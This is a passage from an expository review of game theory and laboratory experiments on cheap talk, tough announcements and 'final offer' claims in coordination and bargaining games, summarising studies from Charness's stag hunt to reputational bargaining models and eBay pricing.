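Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested both orders with students in Barcelona. They played ten rounds of a stag hunt with changing partners, and in each pair one player could send a written message saying which action they intended to take. Each player got 90 if both hunted stag and 70 if both hunted rabbits. If only one hunted stag, that player got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version of the game, and the rabbit hunter got 80.

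When the message came before the choice, 95% of senders announced stag, and both players hunted stag in 86% of all pairings, compared with 16% without messages. Making it riskier to hunt stag hardly changed how well the messages worked.

Charness then had senders record their choice before writing the message, and receivers knew this. In this version of the game, a lone stag hunter got 10. Both players hunted stag in 38% of pairings, compared with 88% when the message came first and 13% with no messages. Senders still announced stag 82% of the time, but only 84 of those 147 announcements were true. A receiver should have hunted stag only if about 85% sure the sender would too, so believing the message lowered receivers' payoffs on average. When the message came first, 110 of 114 stag announcements were true, and believing them raised receivers' payoffs on average.

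The averages in the reversed order hide large differences between groups. Players played only with others in their own group of six. Two of the six groups hunted stag almost throughout, two soon settled on rabbits, and two stayed mixed. With so few independent groups, Charness's most cautious statistical test showed a significant difference between the reversed order and message-first play, but not between the reversed order and play without messages.

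Charness ran a prisoner's dilemma to test whether people simply felt bound by what they had written. In this game, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so a promise to cooperate is neither self-committing nor self-signaling. Senders promised to cooperate 71 times and kept the promise 7 times, so a written promise evidently had little effect when the sender could gain by breaking it.

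Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, varied the payoffs instead of the order. Pairs of students in Manchester announced their intentions, then chose between a safe and a risky action. The risky action paid 1,000 points if both took it and nothing to a player who took it alone. In one game, the safe action paid 800 whatever the partner did, so a player who meant to play safe had nothing to gain by lying. In the other, it paid 900 if the partner took the risk and 700 if not, so Aumann's objection applied.

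| | Safe player is indifferent | Safe player wants partner to take the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Announcements of the risky action | 86% | 81% |
| Both took the risk, without messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both took the risk, with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Agreements to take the risk that both kept | 137 of 148 | 32 of 130 |

People made nearly the same announcements in both games but kept them far less often in the second. A third game gave safe players a reason to be truthful, since they did better if their partner also played safe. In that game, both players followed through on 18 of 25 agreements to take the risk, but only about half of the announcements were for the risky action. Even when language is credible, people may not use it to reach the best outcome. Here, playing safe together already paid 900, so players had little to gain by proposing the risky action.

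Taken alone, the Manchester results support Aumann's view, while Charness's message-first results support Farrell and Rabin's. Payoffs don't explain the difference, because when Charness reran the second Manchester game with one-way messages, both players took the risk in 84% of pairings. Charness suggested that simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret, or that people in Barcelona and Manchester expected different things of each other. Other studies don't settle whether one-way messages work better than two-way ones. According to Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, players in one experiment coordinated on the better outcome 53% of the time with one-way messages and 91% with two-way messages, while in another, with different payoffs, the figures were 52% and 34%.

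These experiments refute the strong form of Aumann's claim, that a message has no effect if it would serve a liar equally well. They are much less encouraging for someone who claims to be bound. That speaker is in the same position as Charness's senders who had already chosen, whose messages lost most of their effect. The listener knows that the fact is settled, but only the speaker knows what it is. The hunters also both wanted to end up at the stag, an advantage that parties to a conflict lack. In the demand game, believing the speaker means accepting 1 when a speaker who was not bound would have settled for 2 each, so a listener has more reason for suspicion than Calliope does.

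### Later theories of talk before play

Crawford (2017), in *Non-Equilibrium Strategic Thinking and the Role of Abstract or Natural-Language Communication*, offered two conjectures about why people depart from Aumann's prediction. The first is that Aumann treats players as already sure which equilibrium they are in, when the problem is their uncertainty about each other, and few people would assume that a message influences no one. The second is that he restricts players to a fixed list of messages, whereas real hunters could discuss the risk and explain why they think it worth taking. Crawford cites a 2016 experiment by Dugar and Shahriar in which free-form messages did much better in the stag hunt than fixed ones.

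Ellingsen and Östling model the uncertainty with "level-*k*" thinking. A level-0 player, who may exist only in other players' imaginations, acts at random and announces the action honestly. A level-1 player responds as well as possible to a level-0 player, a level-2 player to a level-1 player, and so on. Players who don't care which message they send tell the truth. In the stag hunt, a level-1 receiver believes the message "stag" because they imagine an honest sender. A level-2 sender expects to be believed, so they announce "stag" and hunt it.

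Ellingsen and Östling's model also predicts that announcements work in chicken when only one side speaks. They set aside the exact payoffs in the table above, because with those payoffs standing firm and yielding do equally well against an opponent who chooses at random. If the payoff from joint yielding is slightly below 2, every sender above level 0 announces that it will stand firm and does so, and receivers above level 0 yield. If it is slightly above 2, level-1 senders announce that they will yield, and only those at higher levels stand firm. These predictions depend on the small preference for truth. Without it, messages have no effect in the model, so the credibility comes from the honesty that players attribute to others.

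If both sides can speak, each may announce that it will stand firm. Farrell and Rabin compare the result to two pedestrians who keep stepping the same way on a sidewalk. Rabin showed in 1994 that with enough rounds of talk, each player can expect at least what they would get in the other's favorite equilibrium, since anyone can give up and say "You choose." In the chicken table, that payoff is 1. Julian Jamison later showed that, under minimal assumptions about which messages are credible, unlimited meaningful talk leads to some Nash equilibrium. But chicken has one equilibrium in which the speaker wins and another in which the listener wins, so his result doesn't determine who gives way.

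*Correlation through Language Games* (Blume, 2025) examines what talk can achieve in the game of chicken when players may not understand each other. If everyone understands every message and only one player's message counts at a time, talk adds no outcomes beyond the Nash equilibria of the game without talk. If both players speak at once, they can use their messages as a coin toss to decide who stands firm.

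Misunderstanding can raise the average payoff further. In Blume's example, each player gets 4 if both yield. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 5, and if neither yields, both get nothing. If a fair coin toss decides who yields, each player averages 3.5. Now suppose a doctor and a lawyer each speak in their own jargon, and each has a 2/3 chance of understanding the other. Anyone who understands follows the coin toss, and anyone who doesn't understand yields, so they never clash. Both yield a third of the time, and each wins alone a third of the time, which raises the average to 11/3, or about 3.67. Neither gains by cheating, because a player who loses the toss still faces a 2/3 chance that the other will stand firm.

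Blume proved that talk of this kind can produce every correlated equilibrium of chicken, meaning every pattern of play that a trusted mediator could bring about by privately advising each player. The players use the messages to decide whose turn it is to win, and learn nothing from them about each other's resolve. With the payoffs in the chicken table above, misunderstanding would not raise the average payoff, because a one-sided win and joint yielding both add up to 4 and a coin toss already gives each player 2 on average.

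## What people do with tough announcements in the laboratory

In chicken, but not in the battle of the sexes, a speaker who plans to yield benefits from announcing "I will stand firm." If people respond to these incentives, the announcement should work well in the battle of the sexes and badly in chicken.

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, let players announce their planned action before choosing. In some sessions one player spoke, and in others both spoke simultaneously, either once or three times in a row. Crawford reports the share of pairs that coordinated, with one player standing firm and the other yielding.

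| Talk before play | Pairs that coordinated |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Both players, one round | 55% |
| Both players, three rounds | 63% |
| One player | 95% |

When only one player spoke, the pair almost always reached the speaker's favorite outcome. A listener loses nothing by believing the announcement, because yielding to a firm speaker earns more than clashing with one. The listener also cannot reply with a tough announcement.

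### Why rival announcements cancel

Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, had modeled the case where both sides speak. Two firms decide whether to enter a market with room for only one, and each wants to be the one that enters. Farrell assumed that players in identical positions behave alike, so without talk each firm chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between entering and staying out. With talk, the first time one firm says it will enter and the other says it will stay out, they treat this as an agreement and carry it out. They ignore any other pair of announcements.

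In the battle of the sexes table above, a player who stands firm against a yielding opponent gets 2, the one who yields gets 1, and both get 0 if they do the same thing. Let *h* be the chance that each stands firm when nobody has spoken. Standing firm is worth 2(1 − *h*) and yielding is worth *h*, so the players are indifferent at *h* = 2/3. They then coordinate 44% of the time and average 2/3 each, which is less than the 1 a player gets by yielding to an opponent who stands firm.

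The players now get one round of announcements, and each announces firmness with probability *a*. If both make the same announcement, they are back where they started, with 2/3 each. Announcing firmness is therefore worth (2/3)*a* + 2(1 − *a*), and announcing that one will yield is worth *a* + (2/3)(1 − *a*). These are equal at *a* = 4/5, so in 64% of pairs both players announce firmness and still expect only 2/3 each.

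| Rounds of talk | Chance of announcing firmness in the first round | Pairs that coordinate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 44% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 80% | 62% | 0.93 |
| 2 | 94% | 66% | 0.996 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 67% | just under 1 |

Extra rounds of talk help less and less, because a player who expects another chance to talk has little reason to concede now. The average payoff never reaches 1, because a player who offers to yield gets 1 if the other insists and less than 1 otherwise. Every coordinated outcome pays the two players 3 in total, so an average below 1 each means that more than a third of pairs fail to coordinate, however long they talk. Farrell concluded that cheap talk cannot bring complete coordination if there is even a small conflict of interest.

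The exact percentages depend on the payoffs, but the experimental rates rise in the same way, and Crawford judged them very close to Farrell's predictions. Much of a tough announcement's effect in this game evidently depends on the other side staying silent.

### Saying how much it would hurt to yield

In those experiments, all players knew each other's payoffs. In *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025) hid one of each player's payoffs from the other player. Each player got 1 from their own favorite outcome and either 0.65 or 0.9 from the other player's favorite, and only that player knew which. The low value had a probability of 60%. Before choosing, players could announce their value, truthfully or not. Someone who announces 0.65 is claiming that they would give up a lot by yielding, which is a weaker form of the claim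 that yielding is impossible.

When only one player speaks, a selfish speaker should always announce 0.65, because the listener would then give way. Listeners should expect this and ignore the announcement. Among the 144 students at the University of York, however, speakers told the truth 81% of the time, and after truthfully announcing 0.9, they yielded in 87% of cases. Of the 279 announcements of 0.65, 240 were true, so a listener who heard one could raise the probability that the speaker's value was low from about 61% to 86%.

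Pairs coordinated 69% of the time when one player spoke, 63% when both did and 52% when neither did. The advantage of one speaker over two was small, and for coordination it approached statistical significance only in the last five of the 20 rounds.

The temptation to lie was also small, since a speaker with the high value could gain at most 0.1 points, or ten pence, by lying. These speakers lied 21% of the time, but speakers with the low value, who could only lose by lying, still lied 18% of the time. Most of the false announcements may therefore have been mistakes or experiments instead of attempts to profit. A dislike of lying would explain why so many speakers gave up ten pence, but these results don't show whether they would also give up ten thousand pounds.

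### Refusing to volunteer

A tough announcement can also work when there are several listeners. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone in a group benefits if one member makes a sacrifice, but each would rather someone else made it. The tough announcement in this game is "I won't do it."

Suppose three people each gain 4 if anyone volunteers, and volunteering costs 1. In the equilibrium where all three behave alike, each must be indifferent between volunteering, which is worth 3, and staying out. The other two must therefore both stay out a quarter of the time, so each person stays out with probability 1/2, and the chance that nobody volunteers is 1/8. If one of them announces that she will stay out and the others believe her, each of the other two stays out with probability 1/4, and the chance that nobody volunteers falls to 1/16. The speaker's average payoff rises from 3 to 3.75, while the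 listeners still average 3.

Listeners lose nothing by believing the speaker, and a speaker who intends to volunteer gains nothing by denying it, since she pays the cost and gets 3 either way. Feldhaus and Stauf (2016), in *More than words*, found that players in their experiment broke their announcements only 4.5% of the time. One-way talk made the groups more efficient and changed how both speakers and listeners behaved.

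### Chicken

*Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000) reports the corresponding test for the game of chicken, run at the University of Pittsburgh. Participants saw neutral labels for the two actions, which this report calls "stand firm" and "yield". Each cell gives the speaker's points and then the listener's.

| Chicken in the experiment | Listener stands firm | Listener yields |
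|---|---|---|
| Speaker stands firm | 40, 40 | 80, 50 |
| Speaker yields | 50, 80 | 70, 70 |

Twenty students at a time played ten rounds, with a different partner each round. From the second round on, the computer randomly picked one member of each pair to message their partner which action they intended to take. Each point gave a player a 1% chance of winning a dollar.

Players coordinated, with one standing firm and the other yielding, 47.5% of the time without messages and 53.2% of the time with them. The increase was statistically significant but far smaller than the rise from 41% to 95% in the battle of the sexes. If the two players' choices had been unrelated, they would have coordinated 49.2% of the time in the sessions with messages.

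Speakers stood firm after only 43.2% of their tough messages, compared with 37.7% of their soft ones, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Overall, 54.4% of messages matched what the speaker then did. In separate sessions where partners could see a speaker's action from the previous round, that action matched the next one 66.7% of the time.

Listeners yielded after 30.4% of tough messages and 62.3% of soft ones. If they had believed the messages and cared only about their own points, they would have done the opposite, yielding to tough speakers and standing firm against soft ones. With only four sessions, the difference was not significant, but it gives no sign that tough talk intimidated anyone. Duffy and Feltovich suggested that players cared about more than their own earnings, and the pattern looks like people reciprocating both courtesy and defiance.

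Standing firm against tough speakers was also the more profitable response. If *f* is the chance that the speaker stands firm, the listener earns 70 − 20*f* points by yielding and 80 − 40*f* by standing firm. Yielding is better only when *f* is above 1/2, the same threshold as in the demand game. After tough messages, *f* was 0.432, so a listener earned about 62.7 points by standing firm and 61.4 by yielding.

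The tough message did not help the sender. At the rates above, a speaker who announced firmness would average about 52 points by standing firm and 56 by yielding. A speaker who announced a soft intention and then stood firm would average 65. If the players' choices were independent after the message, a tough announcement ended with the speaker winning about 13% of the time and yielding to a firm listener about 40% of the time.

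Espie (2015) tested another version of chicken in a master's thesis at Massey University, *Cheap talk in the game of chicken*. The 180 participants, in pairs, received some money and decided whether to invest it, with one-way messages, two-way messages or none. Messages did not significantly raise the share of pairs who reached an equilibrium outcome. But sole senders used their messages to take charge, while pairs in which both players sent messages became more cooperative.

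This is nearly the reverse of the battle of the sexes, where letting both players talk causes trouble because each insists on winning. One likely reason is that chicken has a fair outcome that is good for both players. When both yield in the Pittsburgh game, they get 70 each, whereas in the battle of the sexes they get nothing. Two people who can talk may settle on the fair outcome even though each could do better by breaking the agreement, and a listener who hears a demand for the larger share knows that a fair alternative was available.

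Crawford's survey offers some evidence that fairness affects how people coordinate. Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio gave pairs of players a public suggestion about which equilibrium to play. When the suggestion was efficient and treated both players equally, 98% of pairs coordinated, compared with 40% without one. When it favored one player, the rate was 16%. Roth similarly found that free conversation in bargaining experiments tended to focus people on one or two standards of fairness. The demand game also has a fair outcome, 2 each, which a listener can get by refusing a speaker who is not actually committed. On this evidence, a listener in that game is more likely to respond as people do in chicken than in the battle of the sexes.

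### Students and small change

In the Pittsburgh game, a clash paid each player 40 points and yielding to a firm opponent paid 50, a difference of ten cents. Listeners who yielded after soft messages gave up about two and a half cents each time, so even a weak impulse to be nice or to punish rudeness could outweigh the money. Larger sums might weaken that impulse without changing the rest of the game.

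The size of the disaster relative to the prize also matters. Suppose each player had lost 940 points in a clash instead of gaining 40. The listener should then yield whenever the speaker's chance of standing firm is above 1/100. If speakers behaved as they did in Pittsburgh, yielding would be by far the better response to both tough and soft messages. We can therefore learn from the experiment how people treat threats they can disbelieve at little risk, but much less about how they would treat the same words from a nuclear power or a union that could close a factory. A disaster on that scale would presumably change how speakers behave too.

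The players were also mostly undergraduates who didn't know whom they were facing and could send only a fixed message. A professional buyer hears "I can't go any higher" every week, and may believe it less than a student hearing it for the second time. The buyer might also meet the speaker again. When Duffy and Feltovich (2006), in *Words, Deeds, and Lies*, let listeners see whether a speaker had lied to the previous partner, speakers became more truthful. But when a speaker's message conflicted with their past behavior, players did about as well as they had with no information at all.

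### Taking some messages literally

Equilibrium theory allows people to ignore every announcement, so it alone can't explain why announcements work so well in the battle of the sexes when only one player makes them. The level-*k* model of Ellingsen and Östling, in which each level of player responds to the one below, offers an explanation for inexperienced players.

In the battle of the sexes, a level-1 speaker expects a random response, so standing firm earns 1 on average and yielding earns 1/2. The speaker therefore announces that they will stand firm, and does so. A level-1 listener assumes the speaker is honest and yields. A level-2 speaker expects the listener to yield and also stands firm. Whenever both players are above level 0, the speaker gets their favorite outcome, which is close to what Cooper and colleagues saw.

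The same reasoning produces conflict when both players talk. A level-2 player expects the other to listen and give way, so they announce firmness, ignore the other's message and stand firm. If both players are level-2, neither gives way. *Let's talk it over* (Crawford, 2017) uses a level-*k* version of Farrell's analysis and partly supports his assumptions about how people use language. But the players' "agreements" fall short of a full meeting of minds, because each may go along with the announced outcome for a different reason.

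The model fits behavior in chicken less well. The Pittsburgh payoffs, like those in the earlier chicken table, leave a level-1 speaker indifferent. The model predicts that every listener above level 0 will yield to a tough announcement, but about 70% stood firm. Experience may partly explain this, since these players had several rounds to learn that speakers who made tough announcements often gave way. The model also leaves out fairness and resentment.

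In *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?*, Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström tested one-way announcements in eight games that people played only once. Speakers used the announcements both to coordinate and to deceive, which changed what listeners believed and did. A combination of equilibrium theory and a close relative of the level-*k* model explained many of the patterns. The behavior of the more sophisticated speakers was hardest to explain.

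So some people take announcements literally and some speakers expect them to, but how many do so seems to depend heavily on the game.

### Threats from defenders who may be committed

In the battle of the sexes and chicken experiments, every player could take either action, and both sides knew it. Dustin Tingley and Barbara Walter came closer to the problem of the commitment claim in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (2011), because their speakers could be either committed or uncommitted. They used an entry-deterrence game, in which a defender faces a series of entrants who each decide whether to challenge it. A committed defender does better by fighting an entrant than by letting it in, while an uncommitted one does better, on that occasion, by giving way. The entrant can't see which kind it faces, and the defender can send it a private threat that costs nothing.

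Both kinds of defender want the entrant to stay out, and the entrant has only two options, so by Baliga and Morris's result the threat should have no effect.

Threats nevertheless deterred entrants in the early periods of play, and defenders who had made a threat were more willing to fight afterwards. Defenders who already felt like fighting may have been more likely to threaten, or making a threat may have made them more willing to carry it out. Either way, entrants had reason to be cautious, even though the threats may not have been commitments in the intended sense. The difference matters more to defenders, who in the second case may have talked themselves into fights they would otherwise have avoided.

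The deterrent effect faded as play went on. Entrants may have learned that uncommitted defenders make threats too. A defender also has less to gain from fighting when few entrants are left to deter, so later entrants had more reason to ignore threats even if they had learned nothing about who makes them.

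## "This is my final offer": claims that risk losing the deal

In the demand game the listener can only yield or refuse, so a free speaker whose bluff fails still gets a payoff of 2. Most real bargainers can also leave. A seller who says "$20,000 and not a cent less" may get $20,000 from a buyer who would otherwise have haggled, or may lose that buyer to another seller. The claim is still costless to make, but it can hurt the seller if the buyer believes it and leaves.

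Suppose the claim wins the speaker an extra *G* with probability 1 − *x*. With probability *x* it drives the listener away, and the speaker loses a deal that would have been worth *L* if it had kept quiet. The claim pays only if

(1 − *x*)*G* ≥ *xL*.

If *G* is 1 and *x* is 0.25, the left side is 0.75 and the right side is 0.25*L*, so only speakers with *L* up to 3 make the claim. A speaker with an *L* of 5 would gain 0.75 on average and lose 1.25. A listener who hears the claim can therefore infer that *L* is 3 or less. From this the listener learns how badly the speaker needs the deal, but not whether the speaker can back down, because a seller with a second buyer waiting can make the claim as easily as one whose employer has forbidden discounts.

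### Why the listener would leave

The condition takes *x* as given, but a listener leaves only if leaving is better than yielding. In the demand game yielding gives the listener 1, so a listener with nowhere else to go stays, and speakers know it. Threatening to leave doesn't help, because the threat is another announcement that the listener would not want to carry out.

Suppose instead that 40% of listeners have another offer worth 1.5, which the speaker can't see and which expires if the listener stays to argue. If the listener leaves, the speaker gets 0. Suppose also that only bound speakers say they are bound. A listener who hears the claim then takes the other offer if there is one and yields if not. A free speaker who made the claim would average 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, less than the 2 it gets by keeping quiet. A bound speaker also averages 1.8 from the claim but would get nothing from silence,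 because the listener would assume the speaker was free and refuse. So only bound speakers make the claim, and the listener is right to believe it.

Both kinds of speaker still want the listener to yield. Baliga and Morris prove that talk must then fail, but their proof covers listeners with two possible actions, and this listener has three. Bound speakers will take a larger risk to win the concession, and they can show this by making a claim that might cause the listener to leave. If one speaker in five is bound, bound speakers now average 1.8 instead of 0, free speakers still get 2, and even a listener with no other offer averages 1.8 instead of 1.6.

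A smaller risk of losing the listener leaves room for some bluffing. If only a quarter of listeners have another offer, a free speaker would average 2.25 from the claim if all the rest accepted it, so more free speakers would start making it. In equilibrium, the claim is made by 40 of every 100 speakers, the 20 who are bound and 20 of the 80 who are free. Hearing it still raises a listener's belief that the speaker is bound from 20% to 50%. At 50%, a listener without another offer is indifferent and yields two times in three, which brings a bluffer's average back to 2. When only one listener in ten has another offer, the rest can yield just two times in nine before free speakers do better by bluffing.

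This depends on the other offer expiring. If that offer stayed open, the listener could refuse, see whether the speaker backed down, and take the other offer only if the speaker held firm. Bluffers would risk nothing, so the claim would again be uninformative.

### Keen and not keen

*Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) gives the classic model of talk that can win a better price but makes a deal less likely. A buyer and a seller each know privately what an item is worth to them. They first say simultaneously whether they are keen to trade. Each then writes down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. If both have said they are not keen, serious bargaining ends. Buyers who value the item highly and sellers who value it little have the most to lose from a breakdown, so they admit to being keen and accept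 a worse price.

Here is a small example with made-up numbers. The item is worth 10 to an eager buyer and 6 to a reluctant one. Giving it up costs an eager seller 0 and a reluctant seller 4. Half of the buyers and half of the sellers are eager. The table gives the price that both sides write down after each pair of announcements.

| | Seller says "keen" | Seller says "not keen" |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer says "keen" | 5 | 7 |
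| Buyer says "not keen" | 3 | No trade |

An eager buyer who says "keen" pays 5 half the time and 7 half the time, for an average gain of 4. If they said "not keen", they would get the item for 3 half the time and no deal otherwise, an average gain of 3.5. A reluctant buyer gains an average of 1.5 by saying "not keen" and 0.5 by saying "keen", because a price of 7 is more than the item is worth to them. Sellers' gains mirror these, so everyone tells the truth.

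In a quarter of all meetings, both say "not keen" and no trade follows. The buyer writes 0 because they expect the seller to write 10, and the seller writes 10 because they expect the buyer to write 0. Neither can save the deal alone, so giving up is rational for each. Yet the item is worth 6 to this buyer and 4 to this seller, so both would gain from trading at 5.

The parties talk honestly only because claiming reluctance can lose the deal. If two reluctant parties always went on to trade at 5, an eager buyer would average 6 by saying "not keen", so everyone would say it and the words would carry no information. Bargainers who can resume talks after a breakdown may therefore find it harder to communicate than those who get only one chance.

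Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026), in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, proved that talk helps neither side in a setting that looks very similar, however many rounds of it there are. In their setting, the seller posts a take-it-or-leave-it price for one item after the talking stops. She always posts the price that is best for her given her beliefs, so the two sides can't punish tough talk by abandoning a profitable deal.

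Their example also shows that a risky message deters only speakers who have something to lose. The buyer values the item at $100, $50 or $10, with probabilities of 5%, 30% and 65%. The seller's cost is $40 with probability 40% and otherwise zero, and without talk she charges $50 in either case. The buyer proposes a code in which he says "B" if his value is $50 and "A" if it is $100 or $10. She charges $50 if he says "B". If he says "A", she charges $100 when her cost is $40 and $10 when it is zero. If he kept to the code, her average profit would rise from $11.90 to $15.60 and his average gain from $2.50 to $2.70.

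If a $50 buyer says "A", there is a 40% chance that the price will be more than he will pay and a 60% chance that he will save $40, so he gains $24 on average. He gains nothing by saying "B", because he would pay exactly what the item is worth to him. In terms of the condition above, his *L* is zero, so no risk of losing the deal is large enough to deter him from lying.

### Round numbers on eBay

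Bargainers do seem to trade price against the chance of a sale. *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) examines eBay listings with a fixed price and a button that invites buyers to offer less. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8–12% lower than items at nearby prices, but were 15–25% more likely to sell. Buyers take a round price as a sign that the seller is eager to sell, and a price such as $98.76 as a sign that the seller will hold out. Choosing one over the other costs the seller almost nothing, because there is always a precise price close to the round one.

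The data cover 10.5 million listings of collectibles from 2012 and 2013. About 20% sold within the period studied, and a round price raised the chance of a sale by three to six percentage points. The average wait for a first offer was 28 days, and a round price shortened it by 6 to 11 days.

Suppose that, near $100, a precise listing sells 20% of the time for $79 and a round one sells 25% of the time for $74. A seller who values the unsold item at $40 gains an average of $8.50 from the round price and $7.80 from the precise one. A seller who values it at $60 gains $3.50 from the round price and $3.80 from the precise one. The two prices are equally good for a seller who values the item at $54. This rough arithmetic suggests that sellers who are happier to keep the item should choose the precise price, which makes them look tougher.

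Sellers did behave as if they had sorted themselves in this way. Backus and colleagues found that when offers were the same fraction of the asking price, sellers with precise prices were less likely to accept and made higher counteroffers. Buyers seemed to understand the signal too, since they clicked on listings with round prices more often in search results.

Items with round prices might have been worse in ways that buyers could see and the researchers couldn't. The researchers checked this using British listings that also appeared on the American site, where a round price in pounds became an uneven number of dollars. Buyers in both countries saw the same item, but British offers dropped more at round prices, by about £2 at £100 and £15 to £19 at £500. Americans could see the price in pounds once they opened the listing, so the comparison probably understates the effect.

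It is harder to tell whether each seller chose the better price for their own situation. Backus and colleagues tried to estimate how impatient a seller would have to be to find the two prices equally good, but their estimates ranged from hugely negative to hugely positive depending on their assumptions about costs. Some sellers who use round numbers may just be careless, but the researchers doubt that this explains much, partly because experienced sellers use them too.

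In *Does cheap talk affect market outcomes?*, Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus found the reverse trade-off. Sellers on eBay who promised to give part of the price to charity, with no way to prove it, were less likely to sell their items but got higher prices when they did.

Neither study involves a seller who says that a lower price is impossible. On eBay, a tough stance drives away some buyers, which deters weaker sellers from taking one. A seller who writes "final offer" on a listing that nobody would otherwise have viewed doesn't run that risk.

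### Attempts to commit that may fail

In the models so far, talk reveals something that was already true, but in others, taking a stance can itself commit the speaker. Fanning and Wolitzky's (2020) survey, *Reputational Bargaining*, divides the formal work on Schelling's idea into two branches. In one, bargainers can try to commit as a move in the game. In the other, they can only make, accept and reject offers, but some may be stubborn by nature.

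*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) models two bargainers who announce demands before either knows how much it would cost to abandon them. If the demands conflict, each privately learns its own cost and decides whether to back down. Suppose they are dividing 10 units and each demands 7. A bargainer who backs down while the other stands firm gets at most 3, so one whose cost exceeds 3 prefers no deal. If each side independently has a cost that high 40% of the time, at least 16% of these disputes end in impasse, even though both sides are rational and a fair split was available.

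In Crawford's model, announcing a demand creates a real chance of being bound by it. Schelling's union officials would create no such chance if they made their demand only to management, without stirring up the members.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen asked in 2008 what happens when attempts to commit are easy to make but succeed only some of the time. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q* below 1, both sides try, and the only reasonable outcome is conflict with probability *q*², or 36% of cases when *q* = 0.6. A bargainer gains little by holding back, because an opponent who has successfully committed to taking nearly everything leaves almost nothing for the side that concedes. If attempts never fail, two outcomes without conflict also become possible, in which one side commits and takes the whole surplus. Here too, an attempt matters because it sometimes works, and merely claiming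 to have made one adds nothing unless the listener can see the attempt.

### Imitating stubborn people

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models a negotiation in which nobody can choose to be bound. A few bargainers are stubborn from the start, always demanding the same share and rejecting anything less. The others imitate them by making the same demand and holding out. Once a bargainer asks for anything else, the opponent knows that the bargainer is flexible, and in equilibrium one of them then concedes almost at once. The negotiation therefore becomes a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up.

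Suppose both sides demand 60%, and each day of waiting reduces the value of any deal by 1%. A side that gives in gets 40%, so it loses 0.4 percentage points by waiting a day, but it gains 20 points if the other side gives in first. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if there is at least a 2% chance each day that the other side gives in. In equilibrium, flexible bargainers randomize when they give in so that each side does so at exactly this rate. If each side starts with a 10% chance of being stubborn, the other side's estimate of that chance grows by 2% a day while it holds out, and reaches certainty after about 115 days, by which time every flexible bargainer has given up. A flexible bargainer expects only 40%, so the two sides together waste a fifth of what they are dividing.

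Small differences in reputation for stubbornness have large effects. If one side's chance of being stubborn is 10% and the other's is 1%, the second side gives in immediately nine times in ten, because otherwise the first side's reputation would reach certainty long before the second's. Abreu and Gul also showed that when stubborn people are extremely rare but of many kinds, the delay disappears and the more patient side gets the larger share.

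In this model, the words "I will never accept less" only identify which stubborn type the speaker might be. The listener grows more convinced that the speaker is stubborn because the speaker keeps refusing acceptable deals, which hurts a flexible bargainer. This also explains why a small prior probability of stubbornness helps the speaker much more here than in the demand game, where a speaker who is free to back down does so after one refusal and has no chance to build a reputation.

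In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested the model in a laboratory by adding stubborn types to a bargaining game. Subjects imitated those types, and the results broadly matched the theory.

A final offer often comes with a threat to end the talks by going to court or to war. Ekmekci and Zhang (2025), in *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities*, added this option to Abreu and Gul's model. Parties with a justified claim issue an ultimatum whenever they get the chance, and parties without one sometimes bluff. The listener must then give in or let the outside authority decide, and a bluffer does badly if the authority decides. Bluffing stops once the listener seems likely enough to have a justified claim too.

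If justified parties tend to issue ultimatums, a party that could issue one looks weaker the longer it waits. Being able to issue an ultimatum can therefore hurt a party, and Ekmekci and Zhang found that it always does when justified claims are very rare.

### A small chance that the announcement binds

Wolitzky (2012), in *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, comes closest to the commitment claim. A bargainer publicly announces a series of demands and then becomes bound to it with probability ε, and only she knows whether this has happened. Wolitzky asked how much she can be sure of getting if all she knows about the listener is that he is rational and believes she is bound with at least that probability. As a share of the total, the answer is

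1 / (1 − ln ε),

where ln is the natural logarithm. She can guarantee herself 30% if the chance is 1 in 10, 13% if it is 1 in 1,000, and 7% if it is 1 in a million.

To secure the guaranteed share, she must announce a modest demand, equal to that share plus compensation for any delay. The listener would reject such a good offer only if he expected a better one soon. When none arrives, he quickly becomes more convinced that she is bound, and eventually accepts. A larger demand would give him a reason to hold out longer.

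The speaker can guarantee herself at least these shares, and she may get more. She can guarantee half only if the chance that she is bound is at least about 37%, and if the chance is zero, the guarantee disappears. The result depends only on how likely the listener, after hearing the announcement, thinks she is to be committed. Wolitzky notes that it doesn't matter whether the announcement creates the commitment or she was stubborn all along. If everyone makes the same announcement and it binds nobody, the listener's estimate of how likely she is to be naturally stubborn doesn't change.

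### Lies and empty threats in ultimatum games

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both usually get nothing, so a selfish responder accepts any positive amount, and a threat to reject a low offer should have no effect. In *Cheap talk in bargaining experiments*, Croson, Boles and Murnighan (2003) let players talk in a version of the game where each side had private information. Players could lie about what they knew or make threats they would lose money by carrying out, and their partners had chances to discover and punish lies.

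Both the lies and the threats changed what proposers offered and how responders reacted, both immediately and over time. Responders do sometimes reject insulting offers at their own expense, so a proposer who hears such a threat can't be sure it is empty. Here, too, a message that is not credible in theory may raise the listener's estimate of a real trait, such as the speaker's temper.

Farrell and Rabin cite an experiment by Valley and colleagues in which bargainers who could talk achieved more of the possible gains from trade than the theoretical maximum for selfish people with private information. They took this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them.

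## Dislike of lying as a source of partial credibility

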